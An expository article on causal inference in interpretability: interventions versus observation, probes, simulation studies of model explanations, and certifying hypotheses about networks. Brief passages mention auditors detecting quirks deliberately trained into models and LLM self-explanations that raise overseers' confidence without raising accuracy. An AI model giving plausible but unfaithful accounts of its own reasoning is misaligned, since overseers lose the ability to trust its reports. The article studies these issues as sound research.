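# Causal inference for explaining and changing machine learning models

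## Three uses of an explanation, and the network as a causal model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, a computer has adjusted to fit a body of data. Many such models are neural networks, which chain together simple arithmetic steps and may have billions of weights. Anyone with access to the weights can follow every step, but usually still won't understand why the network turned down a particular loan application. Work on explainable AI, or interpretability, tries to produce explanations that people can use. Causal inference is an older discipline, used in statistics, epidemiology and economics, that studies what would happen if someone changed one part of a system, and how much of that can be learned from observation alone. Researchers now apply its concepts to the inside of neural networks, because a claim about what some part of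 a network "does" is very often a claim about what would happen if that part were different.

People use explanations of a model for three purposes. Some want to predict its outputs on inputs they haven't tried. Some need to defend a decision, contest one, or judge whether an organisation should use the model at all. Others dislike what the model does and want to know what to change. Ideally, a single explanation would serve all three purposes.

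An explanation that is adequate for one use can fail for another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and assigned lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated the asthma patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. The explanation "asthma lowers the predicted risk" correctly forecasts the model's output. But it doesn't justify using the model for triage, since a hospital that acted on the score would withdraw the treatment that had kept those patients alive. An engineer who wants to repair the model learns from the explanation which input to worry about, but not what to do about it. Deleting the asthma column would achieve little if something else in the record, such as a prescription for an inhaler,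 revealed the asthma.

### What people want explanations for

Several authors have listed the goals that explanations serve. Lipton found five in the literature: trust, causality, transferability to new conditions, informativeness for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. He thinks that in all five cases people ask for an interpretation because the score that training optimises leaves out something they care about, such as the legality of a hiring decision. Molnar, in *Goals of Interpretability*, lists three goals: improve the model, justify the model and its predictions, and discover insights. He adapted the list from Adadi and Berrada (2018), who also included "control", meaning debugging and finding errors, which Molnar counts as improvement.

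Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by where somebody would intervene. Diagnostic-explanations identify the mechanisms in a model that contributed to a particular output. Expectation-explanations describe what kinds of output the model tends to produce. Explication-explanations make an output understandable to the person who receives it. Role-explanations bear on whether the model fits the social position people have put it in. Yao doesn't rank them. Establishing that a prescriber is a doctor doesn't help when a patient has received the wrong drug, but it is what's needed when the question is whether that person may prescribe at all.

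The authors classify the uses of explanations differently, but they agree that the quality of an explanation depends on its purpose. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) makes it depend on the recipient and the circumstances as well, and so treats the search for a "good" explanation as ill-defined at present. Every list includes justification, as trust and fairness in Lipton, the second goal in Molnar, and Role-explanations in Yao. Molnar's "improve" covers changing the model, which Yao's diagnostics also serve. Prediction is less prominent, and Yao's Expectation-explanations and Lipton's transferability come closest to it. It is more prominent in work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, because the worrying behaviour may appear in situations that nobody can yet describe fully enough to run the model on them.

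Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most work in explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified, while control and improvement have tended to be secondary. An explanation can also persuade people without informing them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects examples, including a finding by Adebayo and colleagues about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. These maps can still look plausible after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, so an auditor who sees one may well feel reassured.

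Some items on the lists concern the world rather than the model. Lipton's "causality", and in part Molnar's "discovery", refer to scientists' hope of learning about causes in the world by inspecting a model of it. Causes in the world can easily differ from causes in the model. In the pneumonia model, the asthma entry lowered the predicted risk, although asthma itself did not protect anyone. *FADO* (2026) makes the same distinction for tabular data. It contrasts SHAP, a popular method for crediting each feature with a share of a model's prediction, with a new method that estimates the effect of intervening on each feature in the process behind the data. On small examples, the two can disagree about which features matter. The causes inside a network matter most to anyone who wants to predict or alter it.

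### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers that a part of the network produces while processing one input are its activations. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and converts each one into a long list of numbers, which runs through the whole network as the residual stream. In every layer, several attention heads fetch information from other positions in the text, and a block of neurons does further computation at each position separately. Heads and neurons both read from the stream and add their results to it.

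A head adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so information can bypass the head, and a late layer can read what a much earlier one wrote. A transformer can therefore easily carry the same fact along more than one route.

A component is any part of the network that researchers can read or alter separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations. Researchers need directions because a concept such as "this request is harmful" may be spread over thousands of neurons, with none devoted to it.

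### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for computing each of them. In symbols, every variable V obeys an equation

V = f(parents of V, U),

where the parents are the variables that directly cause V, and U stands for influences from outside the system. A probability distribution over the outside influences completes the model. Once somebody draws values for them, the functions fix everything else.

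An intervention on V, written do(V = v), replaces V's equation with a constant v and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This notation distinguishes P(Y | V = v), the probability of Y among cases where V happened to equal v, from P(Y | do(V = v)), the probability of Y when someone has forced V to equal v. For example, a barometer reading predicts a storm very well, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

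A neural network fits this definition with almost no adjustment. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the variables are the activations, the functions are the network's arithmetic, the causal graph is the order of computation, and the outside influences are the inputs. Someone who has the network's weights knows every function and can overwrite any activation, then run the rest of the computation, whereas epidemiologists have to guess at the functions and can rarely intervene as they please.

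The investigator still has to choose a distribution over inputs and a set of variables. The distribution defines the behaviour under study, so the same weights make one causal model on arithmetic problems and another on legal questions. The architecture defines neurons and heads but not directions, so the investigator has to argue that a direction is worth treating as a variable. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish a network's raw activations from the representations that a researcher obtains by re-describing them in other coordinates. In their view, any claim that a given coordinate is meaningful needs its own empirical evidence.

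### A network with two routes

A network with one input, x, which is 0 or 1, can illustrate the difference between reading a component and intervening on it. Two components copy the input, so M = x and B = x. The output is Y = max(M, B), which is 1 if either copy is 1. M could be an attention head under study, and B the same information bypassing it in the residual stream.

Suppose a researcher records M and Y on many inputs. M predicts Y perfectly, so a probe (a small classifier trained to read a concept off a network's activations) would score 100 per cent. The researcher then takes an input with x = 1 and sets M to 0. B is still 1, so Y is still 1.

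If the last step is instead Y = min(M, B), which equals 1 only if both copies do, the same intervention sets the output to 0.

| Network | x | Y in normal running | Y under do(M = 0) | Y under do(M = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = max(M, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = min(M, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = min(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two networks agree on every variable when they run normally, so neither more such data nor a better probe can tell them apart. For example, P(Y = 1 | M = 0) is zero in both. Intervening on M does distinguish them. If x equals 1 with probability p, then P(Y = 1 | do(M = 0)) is p in the max network and zero in the min network.

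M can still affect the output in the max network, because setting it to 1 when x = 0 switches the output on. It can produce a 1 but can't prevent one. (Whether M was *a cause* of the output when x = 1, given that B would have sufficed, is a harder question, and it matters most to people who must assign responsibility for a decision.) In the min network, M can prevent a 1 but can't produce one alone. A researcher who tried only one of the two interventions would get a misleading picture of either network.

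### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Judea Pearl, who did much to develop structural causal models, sorts questions about a system into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactual. An associational question concerns what one can infer about Y from having seen X. An interventional question concerns what will happen to Y if someone sets X. A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in a case that has already occurred had X been different. According to Pearl, answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. The max and min networks prove this for the step from association to intervention, since they match in normal running but give opposite answers when x = 1 and someone sets M to 0.

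A different example shows what counterfactuals add to interventions. Suppose a network has another input, u, which is 0 or 1 equally often. In one version, Y = u and M plays no part. In the other, Y = 1 exactly when M and u differ. In both versions, half the outputs across many inputs are 1 whether M is forced to 0 or to 1, so M has no average effect in either. Yet in the second version, changing M reverses the output on every input. This can be seen only by running an input and then running the same input again with M changed.

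With a neural network one can do just that, which is a luxury by the standards of other sciences. No doctor can give the same patient the drug and withhold it. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) gives the general principle, that a fully specified structural causal model allows reasoning about counterfactuals, and a network with known weights is fully specified. (If the model picks its words partly at random, one has to keep the random draws fixed too.)

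Anyone who can rerun a network can check what its output would have been had particular activations been different. It is harder to check what the output would have been had the model not taken the request to be harmful, because someone must first establish which change in the activations amounts to that, and the activations aren't labeled with concepts. This difference helps reconcile the ease of rerunning a network with Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

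Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a request. If researchers can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, they have shown that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If they overwrite the activations and the rate of refusal changes, they have shown that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that they found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold when someone tricks the model in a new way. If they take one harmful request that the model answered and find a change to the activations that would have made it refuse, they have learned about that one run. Joshi and colleagues think that published work often describes evidence of association as if it were evidence about interventions or counterfactuals.

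### Scoring an explanation

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question, as distinct from the procedure for estimating it. A probe's estimand is how well one can read a concept from the activations. Someone who plans to change those activations needs a different estimand, which is how much the output would change as a result. For M in the max network, the probe's estimand is as high as it can be, but setting M to 0 does not change the output.

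People rarely want an explanation for the sake of a single number, however. They want something from which they can work out answers to many questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this thought into a formula. Choose a distribution over questions, each of which has a true answer that one could in principle obtain from the network. Let e be an explanation, meaning a simpler description from which one can derive an answer to each question, and let D measure how far the derived answer lies from the true one. The score of the explanation is its expected error,

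L(e) = E[D(true answer, answer given by e)],

where E is the average over questions drawn from the chosen distribution. Lower is better. Whoever uses the formula also has to decide which explanations to admit as candidates. Familiar measures turn out to be special cases. Probe accuracy comes from asking only associational questions and admitting only simple classifiers. For a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour, the usual test is to switch off everything outside the subset and compare the outputs.

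Two possible explanations of the max network are "Y copies M" and "Y copies B, and M is idle", and which one is more accurate depends on the questions asked. A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. Suppose the distribution gives weight a to questions about Y under do(M = 0), weight b to questions about Y under do(M = 1), and the rest to questions about normal running. "Y copies M" is wrong only when someone sets M to 0 while x = 1, so its expected error is a × p. "Y copies B" is wrong only when someone sets M to 1 while x = 0, so its expected error is b × (1 − p). If a and b are both zero, both explanations are perfect. "Y copies B" always gives the right answer to someone who only intends to switch M off, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to force the output on by setting M to 1.

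Predicting a network's outputs and changing the network require different knowledge. Prediction requires knowing how the network behaves when it runs normally, preferably on inputs that have not already been examined. Nothing inside the model causes the input as a whole, so observing an input is equivalent to setting it, and prediction does not require knowing what happens when activations are forced. Changing the network does require knowing this, for the particular kind of forcing intended. An explanation that has low error on normal runs may not have low error when activations are forced. It also may not be the only explanation that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found many incompatible explanations that fitted the same behaviour.

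Justification fits the scheme only in part. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word only for whether it is defensible to use a model on a whole population. They separate this from contesting a past decision and from recourse, which is finding out how to get a different decision in future. Some of the questions people ask under these headings are about the network and have definite answers. For example, to find out whether an applicant would have received the loan with an income $5,000 higher and everything else on the form unchanged, one changes the income entry and runs the model again. Lipton suggests that people can contest decisions with an explanation only if it rests on falsifiable propositions, and the claim about income is falsifiable because rerunning the model could show it to be false.

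Even reliability depends on facts outside the network. To know how often a model errs, one must compare its outputs with what actually happened to people, and Huang and Grote point out that the standard method does this from the model's record on test cases, without looking inside the model. Other considerations have no true answer in the network for the formula to compare against. For example, Huang and Grote mention models that used the cost of a patient's health care as a proxy for the patient's need for it. An explanation of such a model could have zero error on every question about its activations, and it would still be wrong to treat the output as a measure of need. Patching activations also can't settle whether a public agency owes citizens reasons they could reasonably accept. Yao makes the point by distinguishing whether a model functions as designed from whether a model with that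 design can satisfactorily play its role.

The formula also leaves out whether the recipient understands the explanation. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges this limit by excluding studies of human-facing usability from its scope. In the pneumonia case, the decisive question for triage was what would happen to asthma patients if doctors treated them less aggressively. This is an interventional question about doctors, drugs and lungs rather than the network, so an investigator could know how every activation affects the risk score and still have no estimate of what would happen to those patients.

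## Explaining a model in order to predict it

Prediction is the easiest of the three uses to test. One person reads an explanation and guesses what the model will do, and another runs the model and counts the correct guesses. It is much harder to settle whether an explanation describes the "real" mechanism, so some researchers treat predictive success as the test of any explanation.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so an explanation can't be compared with them. It can be tested by checking forecasts made from it. This test doesn't require deciding what counts as a mechanism, or whether a direction in a layer's activations is a genuine part of the network. A forecast is also often what a user or an overseer wants. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model with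 the explanation "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". Although this would be a poor policy, an auditor could use the explanation, if accurate, to work out which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations of models to statistics of datasets. A statistic such as the mean reduces a dataset to one or a few numbers. An explanation algorithm does the same to a function. It takes the model f, perhaps with a distribution over inputs and one input of interest, and returns a short list of numbers. SHAP values, error rates, fairness measures and probes all meet this definition. On this view, asking whether a set of SHAP values is the true explanation of a prediction is as pointless as asking whether the mean is the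 true summary of a country's incomes. It is more useful to ask what question we can use the numbers to answer. For an error rate this is clear, since a low one means that the model will probably label the next case correctly. It is less clear for feature attributions. The various methods are all supposed to measure which features are "important", but they often give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

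Bordt and his colleagues, however, don't treat prediction as the standard for everything. They doubt that a benchmark can give a statistic its meaning, and they think it would be absurd to compare the mean and the median by scoring them on a collection of sample distributions. A predictivist can agree that the comparison is absurd, but only until someone says what the summary is for. Someone who says it is for prediction must also say which predictions, and the results of the experiments depend heavily on that choice.

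### Simulation experiments with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then guesses the output for an altered input. A model is simulatable to the extent that people guess correctly.

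These tests are easy to run badly. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and displays the resulting weights along with a predicted probability. Anyone who sees the LIME explanation of a case can therefore read off the model's output for that case. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, guessed its output on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations attached, and guessed again. In the counterfactual version, the explanations concerned the original inputs and the guesses concerned altered ones. Participants might also guess the right answer instead of predicting the model, so they were tested on a balance of cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. They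 had to guess on every case.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates with some training in statistics or computer science. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the film-review model's output 62.7 per cent of the time and the census model's 70.7 per cent. LIME raised participants' accuracy on the census model by 11.3 percentage points, and no other method clearly helped with either model. When Hase and Bansal grouped the responses by type of test instead, the only clear gain was 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, from a method that classifies each case by its similarity to stored examples.

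These results are weak. With twenty comparisons, about one would cross the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if no explanation had any effect. The margins of error were also wide, at plus or minus eight to thirteen points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants' ratings of an explanation's quality did not appear to predict how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation, which matters for anyone who relies on user satisfaction to judge explanations.

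### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its own answer in prose. Chen and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to such explanations, using language models to write the follow-up questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that this work measured how accurately people predicted the model's answers only when they had the explanation, so it doesn't show how well they would have done without it. They also object to some of the questions. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

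Mayne and colleagues took their altered inputs from real datasets instead. A model might first judge whether a described patient has heart disease and explain its judgement. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's verdict on another patient who differs in at most two recorded features. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it, and the score is

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

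The normalised gain is the share of errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, the gain is 20 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. The gain varied widely by kind of case, averaging 43 per cent on diabetes records and only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

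Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations help because a model has special knowledge of how it decides. They swapped each explanation for one that a different model had written after giving the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and for the other four families it fell by less. They take this consistent difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap, so the predictor evidently learned mostly how models that give the same answer tend to reason about that sort of case.

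The average also includes some bad failures. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, and its explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

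Human readers seem to gain less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An overseer who becomes more confident in this way will check less and be wrong about as often. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's answer. Language models given the same task improved by about 15 to 30 points, but they could decline to guess, so some of that improvement may come from declining less often. They also agreed with the human guesses only about 60 per cent of the time, which makes them doubtful substitutes for people.

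The form of the explanation matters too. In a later experiment, Hong and Roth (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026) had three models answer questions about a passage and asked a judge model to predict their answers to another question about the same passage. They compared the models' own written explanations with ones that named the sentences or words that most affected the answer.

| What the judge received | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points (range over three models) |
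|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The selected evidence, reworded fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning had no such advantage in the earlier study with yes/no questions, so the ranking probably doesn't hold for every task. In the later study, too, much of the benefit carried over between models. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Even if the stated reasoning helps predict an answer, it didn't necessarily produce that answer.

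### Reading the activations instead

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether looking inside the network gives better explanations than these textual ones, using behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out odd responses and look for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of values returned by the code `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in one of 30 attempts.

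A predictor model had to estimate the probability that each edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that turn activations into words. One tool answers questions about activations, another describes them in free text, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites them as a sum of a few labelled features. None of the tools helped. The predictor was scored on how well it ranked true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried.

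This result is surprising because similar tools had helped auditors find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk appears in the activations but not in the prompt, so an auditor can spot it as out of place. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already, but the predictor lacks the connection between the two. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but the free-text tool's output explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

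The predictor could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to guess. The null result therefore isn't evidence against activation patching or steering. It also concerns cases where anyone could find the answer by editing the prompt, but people most want such tools when that isn't possible.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The trained models did this nearly as well as a much stronger outside model. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well, which seems to conflict with the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report. Karvonen and colleagues compared trained predictors and tested only two small models, while Mayne and colleagues compared written explanations, so it is still unclear whether models have such self-knowledge.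 When models were trained to write free-form explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific and often false claims about an edit's effects.

### Probes, and why decodable does not mean used

A probe is a simpler way to read activations, and it has the same problem. Suppose a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether each word is a noun or a verb. Later layers may use that information, or it may be present but unused. The probe may also have learned the answers during its own training, in which case its success depends little on the network.

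Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to check whether a probe is memorising its labels. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to recover it. Because the labels are random, the probe can recover them only by memorising which label goes with each word. If a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs well but does badly on the random labels, its success is better evidence that the activations encode the distinction. This check is needed because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, probes can score well even on randomised networks. However, a control task can't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

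Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, directly tests whether a network uses a concept. The researcher intervenes on the activations by removing the information that a probe could use to recover the concept, lets the rest of the network run, and checks whether the output changes. Because deleting *any* information may disturb the output, the method needs its own comparison, and a sensible one is to delete the same number of randomly chosen directions.

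In the max network from the previous section, where B duplicates M, setting M alone to 0 never changes the output, but setting both to 0 changes every output of 1 to 0. A null result from amnesic probing therefore shows that the network doesn't need the information in the place where the researcher erased it, but the network may still use the concept.

### A floor that more observation cannot lower

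One could still hope that a sufficiently good record of prediction would pin down the effects of interventions as well. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that in general it doesn't. Take all the hypotheses about a system that fit the observed data perfectly. For any two of them, P and P′, let R(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions on which they give different answers. Now take any procedure that looks at the data and settles on a hypothesis P̂. Then for at least one truth P* among the hypotheses that fit,

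E[R(P̂, P*)] ≥ ½ · max R(P, P′),

where the maximum runs over all pairs that fit the data.

This bound holds because, wherever P and P′ disagree, P̂ can match at most one of them. Its error rates against P and P′ therefore add up to at least R(P, P′), so one of the two rates is at least R(P, P′)/2. The procedure can't adjust to whichever hypothesis is true, because both fit the data it has seen. More data helps if it contains new combinations of values. Data from normal running won't include combinations that never come up there, so the lower bound remains as long as hypotheses that fit the data disagree about those combinations.

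If the only permitted intervention is to flip M, the max and min networks disagree every time. R is then 1 and the floor is one half, so no observer is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

Khanzadeh and colleagues illustrate the point with images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects the left of the other two if it is small (below 5) and the right if it is large. The correct label is 1 when the selected digit is large. The ink ranges from green to red, and in the observed images large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green. Someone who labelled these images by colour would therefore always agree with someone who labelled them by shape.

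Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images (images from the same source that were not used in training). Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited single digits, changing a digit's colour or replacing it with one of the other size. The networks disagreed with the shape-based label on 26 per cent of these edits. Colour-based labels disagree with shape-based ones equally often, and the researchers conclude that the networks had learned to go by colour. The explanation that the networks go by the shape of the digits would have correctly predicted their output on every held-out image, but not on all the edited ones.

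### Choosing interventions that separate the hypotheses

As a remedy, Khanzadeh and colleagues propose intervening only when the result would rule out a hypothesis. Their procedure starts with every hypothesis that fits the observations. It finds the lowest-effort permitted intervention for which two hypotheses' predictions differ by more than a set tolerance, performs it on the real network, and discards the hypotheses that predicted the result incorrectly. It repeats this until no permitted intervention within a chosen effort limit could separate any of the remaining hypotheses. If the true hypothesis was included at the start, it is never discarded, so every remaining hypothesis matches its predictions to within the tolerance for all permitted interventions within the limit, including those nobody ran.

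The experiment used 18 separate networks, each built so that every digit has its own sub-network, which reduces it to a single number. The hypotheses described how that number depends on the digit's shape and colour. Certifying a network's behaviour on one image took 13.6 edits on average. Choosing edits at random, with the same stopping rule, took more than eight times as many edits in total. In all 1,728 runs where the hypotheses included the true one, the certificate held for every permitted intervention.

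The guarantee is limited. Each certificate covers one image, and the figure of 13.6 applies to fairly small edits. The limit on edit size was 0.5, while turning a digit from full green to full red has size 1, as does replacing it. The method also needs one known unit for each digit, whereas most networks spread such information over many components.

A worse problem arises when none of the hypotheses is true. In three of the networks, the researchers let the information about the pointer digit bypass the unit that was supposed to carry it. Under every hypothesis, this unit decided which digit to select, so testing that claim could not help the procedure distinguish between the hypotheses. When interventions on the unit were allowed and the cost limit was 1, 97 per cent of runs ended with a false certificate. The procedure gave no warning. Twenty extra interventions, chosen at random, exposed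 69 per cent of the false certificates. More of these checks are needed when errors are rare. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, it takes about 60 random interventions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a certificate that is wrong about 5 per cent of interventions.

### Putting edited inputs in the test set

A predictivist can accept all this and reply that the test set was badly chosen. If people care what the network does with a green 9, the test set should include green 9s, and then the explanation "it goes by shape" will fail, as it should. Counterfactual simulation already works this way, and the prompt edits of Karvonen and colleagues are interventions in this sense. The digit experiment supports the reply. When one in ten training digits had a random colour, creating some mismatches, the networks' error on the edits fell to 3 per cent.

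The reply works for changes to the input, but someone has to think of the right edits. The choice of edits matters because, in the study with 28 participants, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, depending on how the researchers had altered the questions. Someone would also think to test for the colour problem only if they already suspected colour.

An explanation that correctly predicts how a network responds to changes in its input can still be wrong about changes inside the network, because changing an input is not the same as overwriting an activation. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed only edits to the image, their procedure certified the behaviour of the networks with the bypass correctly every time. The surviving hypotheses predicted how the output would respond to any permitted change of colour, but they were still wrong about the unit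 for the pointer digit. If an engineer had trusted them and adjusted that unit to correct the network's choice of digit, the adjustment would have had no effect.

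## Explaining a model in order to justify a decision or its use

Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know the reasons, overturn the refusal, or learn what to change before she applies again. She rarely needs to predict how the lender's model will treat other people. A regulator looking at the same lender may ask whether it should use the model at all. People call all of this justification, but evidence that meets one of these needs can fail to meet the others. "Your account balance was too low" may be a truthful reason, yet it gives the applicant no ground for appeal and doesn't show that balances predict repayment. The regulator may know that the model is accurate across a million applicants without knowing why it refused this one.

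People who must justify a decision made with a model often did not build the model. *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) discusses American judges who consult an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge must explain her sentence, and a higher court may reverse it, so she has her own reasons to want to know how the algorithm works.

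### The case for putting justification first

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that lawmakers want a way to check the basis of a decision against norms such as due process and the ban on discrimination. An explanation is useful if it makes this check possible, but most goals of law and policy have little to do with explanation for its own sake.

Selbst and Barocas consider other grounds for demanding explanations and find them insufficient. One is dignity. The usual literary reference is Kafka's *The Trial*, where a faceless bureaucracy decides a man's fate without telling him why. Tom Tyler's research gives the idea some empirical support, since people may accept an outcome they dislike if the procedure was respectful. Selbst and Barocas agree that dignity matters, but it doesn't determine which explanation to give or how much accuracy to sacrifice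 for it. Another ground is that people need to know how to get a better result next time. Selbst and Barocas object that such advice takes the decision rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects.

Zerilli thinks that a brief explanation is often enough for people to assess a decision. When a town council bans tall buildings, we ask for the two or three considerations that mattered to the majority, typically in terms of beliefs and aims, rather than an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. He argues that this kind of explanation should by default also be good enough for a machine doing an official's job, especially since brains and neural networks are both too complicated to follow step by step. He requires the explanation to be short enough to understand and to predict the system's outputs at least as reliably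 as the reasons people give predict what they do.

We can't call a decision justified without knowing that the factors cited actually influenced it, and Zerilli treats successful prediction as the check on that. The check doesn't always need much information. He cites Dressel and Farid's finding that an offender's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the output of a risk assessment tool that used 137 variables. A brief explanation can also be enough to show that a decision is unjustified. If a tool rated someone a high risk because of his Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, he could challenge the score without knowing anything about the tool's weights.

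Zerilli says such explanations only "purport to justify" a decision, and someone who knows the standards of sentencing or lending has to judge whether the reasons are good.

### Causes and reasons

The cause of a model's output may be a bad reason for it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a network to tell wolves from huskies. Using LIME, the local approximation method from the previous section, they found that the network relied on snow in the background. The explanation correctly identifies what the network used, and it shows why nobody should trust the classification.

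A reason can also justify a decision without having caused it. Zerilli imagines a parole officer with an undisclosed connection to a prisoner. The officer recommends release because of the connection but cites the prisoner's record, which might even support release. Zerilli thinks this isn't a concern with the classifiers he has in mind, because they are too simple to have ulterior motives.

That reply leaves out honest mistakes by whoever writes the explanation. In one of Zerilli's own cases, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race, and an explanation cites race. He grants that this would be somewhat misleading, since race isn't an input, but he still values the explanation if it predicts the scores. He is right if the aim is to spot a pattern of unequal treatment. But a defendant who alleged that the tool had used his race as an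 input would be making a false claim, and a developer who searched the inputs for race would find nothing to remove. A complaint about what the model used needs a causal finding, even if the explanation predicts the scores well.

Even a correct causal finding must be connected to a judgement of value. Selbst and Barocas say that in practice people make this connection by intuition, which works only in easy cases. For example, everyone can see that snow is not part of being a wolf. But suppose the model that predicted deaths from pneumonia had relied on a history of skin cancer. A doctor would be unable to explain the link, even though the pattern might be real. Selbst and Barocas also discuss a report that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. This may reflect a trait that makes people both choosy about software and loyal to employers, or it may be coincidence.

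Some legal scholars would forbid an employer to rely on a relationship that nobody can explain, at least where it disadvantages a protected group. Engineers tend to keep strange relationships and remove only the obviously wrong ones. Selbst and Barocas think both approaches rely too much on our ability to tell stories. They admit that while writing about the wolves and huskies they disagreed over which animal had appeared in the snow, and that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. They recommend looking at how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected, because a description of the finished rules can't show why the model has those rules. Zerilli also accepts that when a model relies on a baffling correlation, even a fairly rich explanation may not allow a reviewer to assess the decision.

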